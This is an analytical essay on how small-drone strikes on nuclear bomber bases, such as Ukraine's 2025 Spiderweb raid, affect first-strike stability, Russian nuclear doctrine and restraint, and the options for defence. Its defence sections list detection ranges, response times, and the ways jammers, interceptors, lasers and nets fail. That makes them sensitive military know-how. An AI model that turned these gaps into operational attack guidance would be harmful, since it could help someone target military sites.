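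Missile defences could make bombers much more important. In one of Kent's hypothetical cases, each side can stop 3,800 incoming missile warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the United States has exactly 3,800 left to retaliate with, and none gets through. If the United States strikes first, 3,200 Soviet warheads get through in reply. Soviet leaders could therefore escape a missile attack only by striking first. Bombers would help to restore the ability to retaliate, because defences against ballistic missiles do not stop them. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that any shift towards reliance on defences would need effective bomber forces on both sides. Drones that can destroy bombers would be much more dangerous after such a shift than they are now.

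### Four responses to short warning

People often say that short warning puts fingers on triggers, but a frightened government has several quite different options:

- **Nuclear pre-emption** would use nuclear weapons against the enemy's nuclear forces.
- **A conventional attack on suspected launch teams** would aim to destroy the drones, or stop the people preparing them, without using nuclear weapons.
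- **Launch on warning** means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands.
- **Delegated authority** lets commanders fire nuclear weapons if an attack kills national leaders or cuts them off.

Drones do little to encourage nuclear pre-emption, because a nuclear first strike can do little to stop them. If the drones are already in a shed near the airfield, destroying the enemy's missile silos will not protect the bombers. The defender loses them whether it strikes first or waits, so the same loss belongs in both F and S. Adding 10 to each raises the threshold from 60/100 (0.60) to 70/110 (0.64). If the drones were the only threat, striking first would start a nuclear war without preventing the loss, and no value of q could justify it.

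A conventional attack on the launch team is much more tempting. Suppose losing the bombers would do 10 units of harm, and having police search a suspicious lorry would do 0.1. The threshold for a search would then be 0.01, so a suspicion with just over a 1 per cent chance of being right would justify one. Nearly all such searches would bother innocent hauliers, but a government can accept that. But the launch team may be in another country. If bombing a warehouse there would start a war that did 5 units of harm, the threshold would rise to 0.5. Intelligence about a few vans or crates will seldom be that good, and a government in a hurry may act on it anyway. This seems the most likely way for drones to cause a first strike, though the strike would probably be conventional.

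Launch on warning is designed to save missiles in silos, which small drones cannot destroy. Launching those missiles would not save bombers from a drone attack. Drones could still make launch on warning more dangerous by disabling radars. A government that normally waited for radars to confirm a satellite alarm would then have to choose between acting on the satellites alone and giving up the option of launching before incoming missiles landed. In their *Introduction*, Trinkunas and Lin expect some states whose forces become newly vulnerable to adopt launch on warning, emphasize pre-emption more, or give commanders more authority to fire.

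Drones probably encourage delegated launch authority more than the other nuclear options, because a state that fears losing the aerials and vehicles that carry its launch orders may want someone else to be able to give them. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines the problem for a much more powerful weapon, a nuclear warhead that enters orbit and comes down before circling the Earth once. Only the president or a successor can authorise American retaliation, so an enemy convinced that an American strike was coming might try to kill the president and most of the successors, even though most of the arsenal would survive. In the formula, this lowers F by stopping the order instead of destroying the weapons. According to the paper, uncertainty and the threat of retaliation would probably deter such an attack in most cases. It suggests planning so that an enemy believes a successor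 with authority to launch would survive.

Small drones are very unlikely to kill a president and a long list of successors at once. But leaders who fear an attempt may delegate launch authority, and each additional commander who can fire is another person who could do so by mistake. Some states may prefer to automate retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* sets out the argument that weapons that shorten warning time could lead countries to adopt systems like the Soviet Dead Hand, which was designed to ensure a response after a first strike. A system triggered by lost communications would be especially risky if drones could destroy the aerials when no nuclear attack had taken place.

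### An attacker without nuclear weapons, or without a name

The threshold applies only if the enemy has nuclear weapons. If it has none, the victim has no nuclear force to disarm by striking first. Ukraine could destroy Russian bombers, but it could not follow up with missiles against Russian silos. In such cases, the nuclear danger comes from suspicion of a third country, as Acton argued about the strikes on Russia's radars.

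How much a drone attack should raise that suspicion depends on who else might have done it. The table uses invented numbers to show how far a drone attack should raise a government's q, assuming a 50 per cent chance that a nuclear rival about to attack would begin with drones.

| q before the drones | q after, if others had a 5% chance of attacking this way | q after, if others had a 40% chance |
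|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 71% | 24% |

A raid is less alarming when the attacker is obvious. Russia's situation in June 2025 was closer to the right-hand column, because Ukraine had been attacking its bombers for years, had a plain reason to do so and claimed the operation the same day. The dangerous case is at the bottom of the middle column, where the same raid, in a severe crisis with no other likely attacker, would push a government past a threshold of 0.6. It would do so by changing what leaders believed, and the number of bombers destroyed would hardly matter.

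Small drones make this kind of mistake easier because they leave no track back to the country that sent them, and their parts may be on sale in dozens of other countries. Months after the flights over Barksdale, no culprit had been publicly named. Investigators may identify the people who parked a lorry long before they learn who paid them.

A third party could exploit the confusion. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) listed attacks inspired by mischief alongside accidents and false alarms among the dangers that nuclear forces had to withstand. Strategists call a war that an outsider provokes between two others "catalytic". At the time, an outsider might have needed its own nuclear bomb to make the provocation convincing. Now a small state, or perhaps a well-financed group, might damage a bomber base with drones like those the victim's main enemy uses. There is no public evidence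 that anyone has tried this against a nuclear power. Schelling also noted that two rivals gain less, though still something, from making their warning systems less sensitive when they have to guard against attack from elsewhere.

A large, well-protected nuclear force is the best safeguard against blaming the wrong country for an attack, because it gives the government time to investigate. A government whose missiles will mostly still be there next week can wait for the findings, while one that expects to lose them within the hour may have to act on its first guess about who attacked.

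The attacker can misjudge as well. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that, without a major Russian response to Spiderweb, Kyiv may conclude that missile bases and submarine facilities are also safe to attack. But bombers are less central to Russia's deterrent, so restraint after an attack on them may not predict Russia's response to an attack on a submarine base. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* applies the lessons of Spiderweb to Asia, where the risk would be more direct. If the United States or an ally destroyed Chinese bombers in this way, Chinese leaders would face an attack with a nuclear power behind it.

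### Leaders and history

Leaders do not calculate like this, and Ellsberg knew it. He called his framework "at most, ... a machine for asking useful questions" and listed ways it could fail, including impulsive decisions and subordinates who act without orders. Davis's *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (RAND, 1989) tried to represent how people might actually reach such a decision. Trinkunas and Lin go further in their *Introduction*, arguing that research in psychology has made the assumption of rational leaders untenable because people make large, systematic errors, especially when surprised or short of time.

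It is hard to know whether real leaders would be more or less likely to strike first than the formula implies. An overconfident leader may expect a loss of 60 from a first strike when the true loss would be 90. A frightened one may treat a 5 per cent risk of attack as a near certainty. But many leaders would also be very reluctant to start a nuclear war, even if they thought the enemy might. If that reluctance counted as another 30 points of loss, it would raise a threshold of 0.6 back to 0.9. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real president, so the formula is useful for showing whether a change makes a first strike more or less attractive, but poor at predicting when anyone will act.

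Nuclear-armed states seem reluctant to strike first. None has launched a nuclear first strike on another, despite several frightening crises and large shifts in the balance of forces. This record is not strong evidence against the formula, which also implies restraint when thresholds are near 0.9 and q is a few per cent. A better test is a case in which striking first seemed to carry little risk. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons before it tested its first bomb in October 1964, yet the United States held back. An attack would have been preventive rather than pre-emptive, but the restraint suggests that leaders weigh consequences that F leaves out, such as a wider war or the reaction of allies.

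There is less historical evidence about drones. Most Cold War crises involved two nuclear states that knew whom they were facing, and nuclear powers have very rarely had to respond to a damaging attack on their nuclear forces without knowing who was responsible.

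## Why attacks on nuclear-associated forces have not led to nuclear use

No attack on nuclear-associated forces has yet led a state to use a nuclear weapon, though analysts disagree about how reassuring that is. When Russia's bombers were attacked in June 2025, it knew within hours who was responsible, and its published nuclear doctrine seemed to cover such an attack, but it responded with conventional drones and missiles.

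### What Russia's doctrine permits

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English version, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), one condition for nuclear use is hostile actions against critically important state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". An American translation, the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), refers to "a strike" on this infrastructure rather than "actions" against it. The Russian word, *vozdeystviye*, is closer to "influence" or "effect", so the condition could cover a cyberattack as well as a bomb.

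Russia's 2020 doctrine already contained much the same condition. The 2024 revision lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to conventional aggression from a threat to "the very existence of the state" to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The revision also added a condition about mass air attacks, including drone attacks, that cross the Russian border.

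Russia's doctrine permits nuclear use under the listed conditions but does not commit Russia to it. Russia "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons, the conditions "enable the possibility" of using them, and the president decides. The doctrine also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle of deterrence. The closest it comes to a promise is a line about making adversaries realise "the inevitability of retaliation", which does not specify nuclear retaliation.

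In its 2024 report on nuclear employment, reprinted in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2025), the Biden administration pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It kept the option of using them against all other states in response to some non-nuclear attacks with "strategic effect". The United States could not have answered a Spiderweb-style raid by a compliant non-nuclear state such as Ukraine with nuclear weapons without first abandoning the pledge.

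Commentators often treat Spiderweb as a clear case of what the Russian doctrine warned against. The text is less clear than that.

| Condition for possible nuclear use | Did Spiderweb meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reliable data on a ballistic-missile launch against Russia or its allies | No |
| Use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against them | No |
| Actions against infrastructure whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation | Arguable |
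| Conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territory | Hard to argue from one raid |
| A massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border | No, the drones took off inside Russia |

Whether the third condition was met is arguable, because bombers are part of Russia's nuclear forces but losing some of them left its missiles able to retaliate. A warning radar or a command centre fits the wording better than a bomber. The test also seems to depend on the target's importance rather than the damage done, so even a failed attack on a vital command centre might qualify.

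Another clause treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with the participation or support of a nuclear state as a joint attack. Moscow could apply it to almost anything Ukraine does with American, British or French help. But the clause only widens the list of attackers, without specifying how Russia would respond to them.

### What Moscow did after Spiderweb

On 4 June 2025 the Kremlin warned that "military options are on the table", according to Polskie Radio's *Trump says Putin vows response to Ukrainian drone strikes* (2025). Putin and President Trump spoke for 75 minutes the same day, and Trump wrote that Putin had said "very strongly" that he would have to respond to the attack on the airfields. Putin's aide Yury Ushakov told reporters only that the leaders had "touched upon" the strikes (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump warns Putin will seek revenge for Ukrainian drone strikes*, 2025).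 The next day the Kremlin confirmed Trump's account (MNI's *Kremlin Confirms Putin Told Trump Of Response To Ukraine Drone Strike*).

Ushakov gave more prominence to Trump's assurance that the United States had not known of the attack in advance, and TASS put it in the headline of *Trump tells Putin he was unaware of Kiev plans* (2025). A government looking for grounds to invoke the joint-attack clause would hardly have publicised that assurance. Putin also used the call to offer help with American talks on Iran's nuclear programme, so ordinary diplomacy was continuing three days after the raid.

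Within a week of Spiderweb, Russia attacked Kyiv with about 400 drones and 40 missiles, according to Foreign Affairs, and described the strikes as an answer to Ukrainian terrorism. It is hard to tell how much of this was retaliation. Ukraine's air force had counted 472 Russian drones, though only seven missiles, on the night before Spiderweb. Russia was already bombing Ukraine about as heavily as it could, and it may have called the raid retaliation when it would have carried it out anyway.

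Russia stepped up its nuclear signalling in 2026 as Ukraine's long-range strikes increased. In May Russia held a three-day nuclear exercise with 64,000 troops, more than 200 missile launchers and 13 submarines, according to AP's *Russia holds massive drills of its nuclear forces* (2026). The defence ministry said the exercise concerned the use of nuclear forces "under the threat of aggression". Reuters reported that Putin, during the exercise, called nuclear use an exceptional measure of last resort.

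The most explicit statement came on 23 November 2026 from Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. In an article summarised in TASS's *NATO, Ukraine creating threats to nuclear security, NPT*, he wrote that Ukraine and NATO had "formally" already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. He said Russia had held back because events had created no "immediate necessity" and because the president weighs the harm done against the response. This is close to the doctrine, but he also claimed that in some circumstances the president is "not only entitled but also obligated" to use nuclear weapons, and the doctrine contains no such obligation. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the article was meant to frighten Western governments into making Ukraine stop its strikes.

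### Four explanations for the restraint

**The losses did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate.** Russia would have kept nearly nine tenths of its ready warheads even if it had lost every bomber. Starchak made the same point nine days after the raid, noting that aircraft account for only 12 to 13 per cent of Russia's strategic launchers. This explains very well why Russia did not panic. It explains less well why Russia did not use or threaten a nuclear strike as punishment, since a state can want to punish an attacker that has done it no lasting harm.

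One explanation is that Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States. Starchak argues that it exists to prevent a global war and that attacks like Spiderweb, within a local conventional conflict, will not provoke a nuclear response. But the doctrine defines a potential adversary as any hostile state with weapons of mass destruction or strong conventional forces, and it also aims to deter states that lend their territory for an attack. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States and was later NATO's deputy secretary general, writes in Foreign Affairs that in 2022 Putin "evidently came close" to using short-range nuclear weapons to stop a rout of his troops in Ukraine. If so, he did not see them as useful only against the United States, which also weakens this explanation.

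**A nuclear strike on Ukraine would have gained Russia little and done it enormous political damage.** It would not have brought back any bombers or helped Russia find the next truck carrying drones. Gottemoeller credits Russia's restraint in 2022 to doubts among Putin's own commanders, public opposition from Xi Jinping and Narendra Modi, and probably private American pressure. Gideon Rachman of the Financial Times writes that Washington is thought to have threatened to enter the war directly, according to a summary of his column by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. Zelenskyy has said that other leaders told him China's warning amounted to an ultimatum (Vesti, a Bulgarian news site), though this account is second-hand and suited him.

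The evidence for this explanation is mostly about 2022, and it is not first-hand. Gottemoeller had left NATO in 2019, and in The Irish Times' *Putin was talked out of using nuclear weapon against Ukraine* (2026), she says only that she believed Putin was ready to strike. Still, on her account, Russia came closest to nuclear use in 2022, when its army was collapsing and nobody had destroyed any of its nuclear forces. In June 2025 it lost part of those forces while its army was advancing, and no outsider saw it prepare a nuclear strike. This suggests that Putin cared more about what a nuclear weapon could do on the battlefield than about which equipment Russia had lost.

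**Ukraine and Russia were already at war.** Russia could respond the same week with weapons it was already using every night. It also knew who had attacked and why, and had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. A peacetime raid would have raised questions about who was responsible, why, and what would come next. But the war also left Moscow few conventional ways to show that this attack was different. That might have made a nuclear threat more tempting, but there is no sign that it did.

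The third explanation seems to me the wrong one to treat as complete and the hardest to do without.

Russia's restraint in both 2022 and 2025 can be explained by its weighing the gains of nuclear use against the costs, but the gains looked small partly because Russia had lost so little and could already retaliate by other means. Russia showed the same restraint after the 2024 attacks on its warning radars, which had no role in the war comparable to the bombers' conventional one, so that role, which analysts also cite, cannot be essential to the explanation.

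### Massa, Gottemoeller and their critics

Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued within days of Spiderweb that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks on nuclear forces. He called the belief that such attacks create overwhelming pressure to use nuclear weapons "empirically unsupported". He also expected no Russian nuclear retaliation, and there has been none in the year and a half since.

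Massa's argument is strongest against the idea that escalation is automatic, but few of the specialists believe that. James Acton, who has done much to publicise the danger, called nuclear use unlikely even after the strikes on the radars. Massa also makes an exception for attacks that could destroy a large part of an arsenal, which he thinks may well lead a state to use nuclear weapons to force the attacker to stop. This exception matters because he also suggests that drones might help the United States threaten China's growing nuclear forces. Russia's response to Ukraine is a poor guide to how China would react to another nuclear power preparing a large-scale attack on its arsenal.

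Gottemoeller argues instead that nuclear threats no longer deter conventional attack, though they still restrain nuclear powers from fighting each other. Ukraine hit Russian bombers despite Russia's nuclear doctrine. Iran fired missiles at Israel despite Israel's presumed nuclear arsenal, and in March 2026 targeted the Dimona reactor, which produces Israel's plutonium. Yet Russia has avoided attacking NATO territory, and NATO has increased its aid to Ukraine in measured steps. India and Pakistan fit her argument less well, since both have nuclear weapons and fought anyway. Gottemoeller thinks the fear of escalation helped in that case by bringing in outside powers to stop the fighting.

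She repeated the argument in the Financial Times on 1 December 2026. According to Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, she added that Ukraine had warned it would hit the Kerch bridge to Crimea if Russia attacked the bridges over the Dnipro, and then hit it. She also thinks a declaration on reducing nuclear risks, which Putin, Xi and Trump issued in Shenzhen in November 2026, has raised the political cost of nuclear use. The declaration came too late to explain Russia's actions in 2025.

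Gottemoeller's evidence shows that nuclear weapons do not reliably prevent conventional attack, but this is not new. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. Ukraine was also especially hard to deter, because Russia had already invaded it. Nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and dropped. Loss and Westgaard (2026), in *The Bear With The Bomb*, argue that Russia's arsenal has considerably intimidated the West, delaying arms deliveries and keeping Western troops and fighter jets out of Ukraine. Gottemoeller would probably accept most of that. They disagree mainly about whether to call it a success for Russia.

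### Whether restraint could run out

A state that is attacked repeatedly may eventually decide that its restraint invites more attacks. Gottemoeller argues that repeated failure to carry out threats like Russia's either discredits them or creates "unbearable pressure to escalate". Medvedev's talk of obligation could be an early sign of that pressure, but it is more likely an easy substitute for action, since Moscow has used him to deliver nuclear threats for years.

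A nuclear power might also retaliate against a country other than the attacker. International Policy Digest's *The Drone That Shook the Bomb* warns that Russia's restraint may embolden other non-nuclear states, and that a nuclear power may prefer to punish the attacker's nuclear-armed backer. Russia has moved somewhat towards this, at least in words. AP reports that in April 2026 Russia's defence ministry published a list of European factories that it said made drones for Ukraine, and warned of "unpredictable consequences". Russian hawks want conventional strikes on Ukraine's European allies. Interia's *Putinowi kończy się nuklearny straszak* reports that Rachman expects Moscow to look for other ways to restore Western fear, such as more sabotage and other covert attacks on NATO countries.

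Russia already revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024, which AP describes as an attempt to stop the West from letting Ukraine use longer-range weapons against Russia. Ukraine carried out Spiderweb about six months later, so the revision did not protect the bombers. Moscow could revise the doctrine again, but another written warning would have the same difficulty deterring attacks. Starchak points to a less visible response, in which Russia makes up for lost bombers by adding to its missiles and submarines, with no working inspections to show the size of the buildup.

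### Wargames and surveys

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames to study whether drones make crises escalate. Groups of national security professionals worked through similar crises in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, which was a drone for some groups and a crewed aircraft for others. The groups that lost a drone tended to retaliate less forcefully. Comparing small groups shows the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

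The result is consistent with what happened in 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

But these games do not directly test strikes on nuclear forces. The players had to decide how to respond to the loss of a drone, whereas Russia had to decide how to respond to a drone attack that destroyed bombers. Part of the players' reasoning might still apply. Russia's defence ministry reported no casualties among its servicemen in Spiderweb, and a government may feel less pressure to escalate when none of its crews have died. Nobody has tested whether that holds when the losses include nuclear-capable aircraft.

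*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players that is more relevant to this problem. Teams differed in whether they had a cyber weapon that could disable the opponent's nuclear command system, and in whether their own system was vulnerable to one. Vulnerability did not push teams into immediate nuclear pre-emption. The greater danger was that confidence in their cyber weapon led teams to attack the opponent's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams were also more inclined to delegate or automate launch decisions. If drones have similar effects, the attacker's overconfidence may be more dangerous than the victim's fear. However, a cyberattack does not produce televised images of burning aircraft, as a drone strike can, and the players did not face real consequences.

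Surveys give some reason to doubt that public revulsion would hold leaders back. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, roughly 60 per cent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if the alternative was a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The question concerned a war that Iran had started, and American answers cannot show what Russians would accept. Still, the result suggests that the limited military usefulness of nuclear strikes and foreign pressure explain restraint better than a taboo enforced by voters.

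### What six cases can show

The table lists six attacks since 2022 that damaged or threatened nuclear-associated forces. The first is a pair of Ukrainian raids on Engels-2 that, according to Starchak, damaged at least two Tu-95MS bombers.

| Attack | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | Did the damage threaten nuclear retaliation? | Were the two sides already fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels-2, 2022 | No | No | Yes |
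| Armavir and Orsk, 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| Nur Khan, May 2025 | Yes | No, as far as is known | Yes |
| Spiderweb, June 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| American-made radar in Qatar, 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Engels-2, 2026 | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns hardly vary. Limited damage and an existing war could each explain the restraint, and we cannot tell from these cases how much each contributed. None of the cases involved an attack in peacetime, by an unknown attacker, or on enough of an arsenal to put retaliation in doubt.

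Six cases are enough to reject the idea that such attacks are very likely to lead to nuclear use. If each attack had an even chance of doing so, the chance of six in a row without nuclear use would be only 1 in 64. Six cases are much weaker evidence for telling a small risk from a very small one. The chance of no nuclear use in six attacks is about 74 per cent if the risk per attack is 5 per cent, and 99 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should still give the higher one a 43 per cent chance of being right. Yet over 20 more attacks, the higher risk would add up to a 64 per cent chance of nuclear use, and the lower one to 2 per cent.

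Even that calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the cases as independent. Four of the six involve Ukraine attacking Russia under the same Russian president, so they may reveal more about Putin than about nuclear states in general. The outcome is also a crude measure, because it doesn't show how close leaders came to a different decision. In July 2024 Gottemoeller told Baker (2024) that Russia's nuclear threats had not come with any visible rise in the readiness of its forces. Public evidence can support that observation, but it cannot show what leaders discussed in private.

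## Defending bombers, changing alert practice and agreeing limits

A government can try to protect its bombers by stopping drones before launch, in flight or at the aircraft. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, estimates the cost of much of the equipment for stopping drones in flight and finds that no single system gives full protection. The table also includes measures that depend on police work, construction or moving the aircraft.

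| Remedy | What it interrupts | Rough cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for launch teams | Preparation | Police and intelligence work | The preparations look like ordinary freight |
| Detectors | Surprise in the last minutes | Part of a $74 million system per base | Trees, birds and radio noise |
| Jammers | The pilot's link | About $13 million per base, with detectors | Some drones need no radio link |
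| Interceptors | Flight | $130,000 a shot for one American type | Too many drones at once |
| Nets and light covers | The last few metres | Under $400,000 a structure | Bad weather, repeated hits |
| Hardened shelters | Damage to the aircraft | About $30 million per B-21 bomber | Heavy bombs, open doors |
| Decoys | The choice of target | Little, for paint and scrap aircraft | Pilots or software see through them |
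| Dispersal | Concentration at one base | More bases to staff and guard | Weaker defences at each base |
| Bombers ready to take off | Time on the ground | Crews, fuel and wear | The drones arrive first |

### Before and after launch

Searching the land around a base is the only one of these remedies that can stop an attack before any drone takes off. But about 380 square kilometres of land lie within seven kilometres of the fence at CBO's model base, a square with five-mile sides. Police cannot check every shed and lorry in an area that size each day, so they need a tip.

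At bases abroad, intelligence about a threat usually has to come from the host country. A former NATO supreme commander writes in *US bases overseas are becoming prime targets* (The Korea Times, 2026) that British information probably prompted the bombers' withdrawal from Fairford. He calls such intelligence-sharing inconsistent and wants warnings to reach the heads of both countries' intelligence services as well as the local commanders. He also suggests closing some redundant or vulnerable bases among the roughly 750 American installations overseas.

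Once the drones are flying, their distance from the target determines how long the defenders have to respond. The times below are for a flight to the equipment itself at 21 metres per second, the speed of a common camera drone.

| Equipment | Range in CBO's study | Flight time from that range |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 6 miles | 7 min 40 s |
| Radio-signal detector | 2.5 miles | 3 min 12 s |
| Ordinary camera, in good light | 2 miles | 2 min 33 s |
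| Fixed jammer | 1.5 miles | 1 min 55 s |
| Handheld jammer | 550 yards | 24 s |
| Net launcher | 300 feet | 4 s |

If trees hide the drones from radar, defenders may first notice them with the radio-signal detector. The defenders would then have 77 seconds to decide what the drones are before they come within range of the fixed jammers. Neither the detector nor the jammers would work against a drone that needs no radio link.

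Interceptors work against those drones too. CSIS reports that the US military bought 690 Coyote interceptors at $130,000 each in fiscal 2025, so each cost at least 65 times as much as a Spiderweb drone. A defender should compare the interceptor's price with that of the aircraft it saves, although people often cite the price ratio between interceptors and drones to show that defence is unaffordable. Firing one interceptor at each of Spiderweb's 117 drones would have cost about $15 million, far less than a bomber. Supply is a bigger problem, since the year's purchase would cover fewer than six such attacks even if no interceptor missed.

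Lasers would cost little per shot, but CBO says they need to stay on a drone for tens of seconds. At 20 seconds per drone, one laser would take nearly eight minutes to destroy the 23 or so drones in an average Spiderweb truck, while the drones would fly seven kilometres in about five and a half minutes.

The most comprehensive of CBO's five options for one base combines four radars, 12 fixed radio detectors and jammers, four interceptor systems and 16 handheld jammers. Buying and installing it would cost about $74 million, and the equipment would last four or five years. Including support and a company of 66 soldiers to run it, the yearly cost would be roughly $26 million to $30 million. CBO assumed ideal conditions for each system and says a large enough attack could still overwhelm the full set.

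At that price, equipping the five main American bomber bases would cost about $370 million. The Air Force asked for $1.5 billion for air base defence in fiscal 2027, but only $100 million was for countering small drones, according to Defense Daily's *Nearly All of USAF’s $1.5 Billion FY 2027 Request For Airbase Air*. The rest was for defence against missiles. The $100 million would not cover two bases, though other Pentagon programmes also buy counter-drone equipment.

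### What American law allows

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is normally a crime. Jamming a drone's radio link or intercepting its signals can break other laws. In 2016 Congress enacted Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code, which exempts the military from several of these prohibitions at designated sites, including those with a nuclear deterrence mission. Personnel there may track a threatening drone, jam it, seize it or use reasonable force to destroy it.

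Bomber bases have more legal freedom than many other installations, but they still have to coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration because jamming can affect other aircraft. The Congressional Budget Office notes that danger to civilians is another consideration behind the rules. A missile that misses its target, or the explosive carried by a downed drone, could land on people nearby. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon has been looking for ways to stop drones without endangering bystanders, which it calls "low-collateral defeat".

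In January 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance telling commanders that their authority extended beyond the base fence, but it did not let airmen search a truck on a public road. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 keeps the armed forces out of most police work, so a commander worried about a parked truck has to call the police.

These legal limits matter more during flights like those over Barksdale, when nobody knows what the drones are for, than once drones are diving at aircraft, when commanders may always act in self-defence. Soon after Spiderweb, CSIS argued that domestic defence would need new legal authorities and closer coordination between federal agencies and local governments, as well as new equipment. Congress and the Pentagon have since loosened some rules, but several organisations still have to act within the same few minutes.

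### The American argument over shelters

The US Air Force began to doubt the value of aircraft shelters in 1991, when American aircraft destroyed Iraqi shelters with 2,000-pound bombs. The Cipher Brief's *Drones Are Changing Warfare And America Isn’t Ready* says the service concluded that shelters were a poor investment and planned instead to spread aircraft among small, remote airfields in wartime.

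General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, still largely holds that view. In Breaking Defense's *USAF Chief Wilsbach on hardened shelters, T-7 flight and F-35 delays* (2026), he says that either side can destroy anything less than about 100 feet underground, so paying for an impervious shelter makes no economic sense. He would rather spend the money on weapons that stop incoming missiles and drones, partly because a defensive weapon can be moved, while a shelter "doesn't go anywhere". The Air Force is also creating a new career field for people who defend airfields.

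The best-known case for building hardened aircraft shelters comes from Tom Shugart, a retired submarine officer, and Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute. According to Military Times' *Calls for tougher US bunkers, hangars go back years, analysts say* (2026), they found that China had more than doubled its shelters between 2010 and 2020, to about 800, while the United States and its allies built two in the Indo-Pacific. Shugart argues that one missile that scatters small bombs can wreck several aircraft in the open, while shelters force the attacker to use a separate missile on each shelter. He accepts that a missile can destroy a shelter, but estimates that the missile costs $20 million and the shelter $5 million.

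Bombers need larger shelters, which the two analysts estimate would cost $30 million each for the B-21, the new American bomber. The aircraft itself costs about $600 million. At those prices, a shelter pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the aircraft over its lifetime by more than five percentage points. Shelters for 100 B-21s would cost $3 billion, twice the Air Force's 2027 request for air base defence.

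Wilsbach and Shugart are arguing mostly about missiles. Against small drones, Wilsbach already favours physical cover, because he says nets that keep a drone costing a few hundred dollars away from a $2 billion aircraft are "really cheap" and work. CBO describes light structures of chain-link mesh for under $400,000, although one large enough for a B-52 would probably cost more. A swarm can break through a net, and a charge that explodes against one may still throw fragments into the aircraft. Still, the United States does not have to settle the argument about concrete before protecting its aircraft against an attack like Spiderweb.

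The war with Iran strengthened the case for aircraft shelters. On 27 March 2026 an Iranian strike destroyed an E-3 radar plane worth up to $500 million that was parked in the open in Saudi Arabia. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "more and more bunkers". After the bombers left Fairford, Trevithick (2026) wrote in *Glaring Lack Of Investment In Aircraft Shelters Highlighted By B-1B's Sudden Retreat* that it might take a disaster to make the Air Force invest in shelters.

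Congress has taken partial steps to protect bombers. Defense One (2025) reports that the planned B-21 facilities at Ellsworth in South Dakota include outdoor shelters and an alert facility. *US agency approves nearly $400m to construct B-21 bomber facilities*, in Construction Briefing, puts the work there at $378 million. The shelters keep off sun and snow, but a drone can fly in through an open side. According to Defense Daily, the appropriations committees said they were concerned that open-sided shelters may not be suitable for some aircraft.

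The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists counter-drone technology and air and missile defence among the areas where the committee would add money. RealClearDefense's *Closing the Missile (Defense) Gap* (2026) urges Congress to fully fund the missile-defence part of the Air Force's request. By late 2026, then, the United States was putting more money into missile defence than into covering its bombers.

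Britain was also debating how to protect aircraft at its bases. The National's *British MPs seek better protection for US war planes* (2026) reports that only a handful of British bases have hardened shelters. John Cooper, a Conservative MP, told the defence minister, Luke Pollard, that the rows of aircraft at Lossiemouth, a base in Scotland, looked like "the Russian drone jockey's dream". Pollard said the government had added guards and police where needed. That week the United States flew all its refuelling tankers out of another British base, Mildenhall, after a reported Iranian threat, the second such departure in about six weeks.

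### What Russia has built

Russia started building aircraft shelters before Spiderweb. An open-source analyst found that the work began in autumn 2024 and had reached 14 airfields by June 2025, according to UNITED24 Media. Most of the shelters were for fighters at bases near Ukraine. Satellite images in RFE/RL's *The Coverup* show shelters at Millerovo, less than 20 kilometres from the border, where jets stood exposed in 2021.

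Russia is building shelters for its bombers at Engels-2. TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers* counts 17 under construction in a June 2026 image and says work reportedly began in April 2025. If that date is right, the shelters are more likely a response to long-range drones than to drones launched from trucks, since Ukraine had hit a weapons store at the base in March 2025. TWZ says the programme has no precedent for Russia, even from the Cold War.

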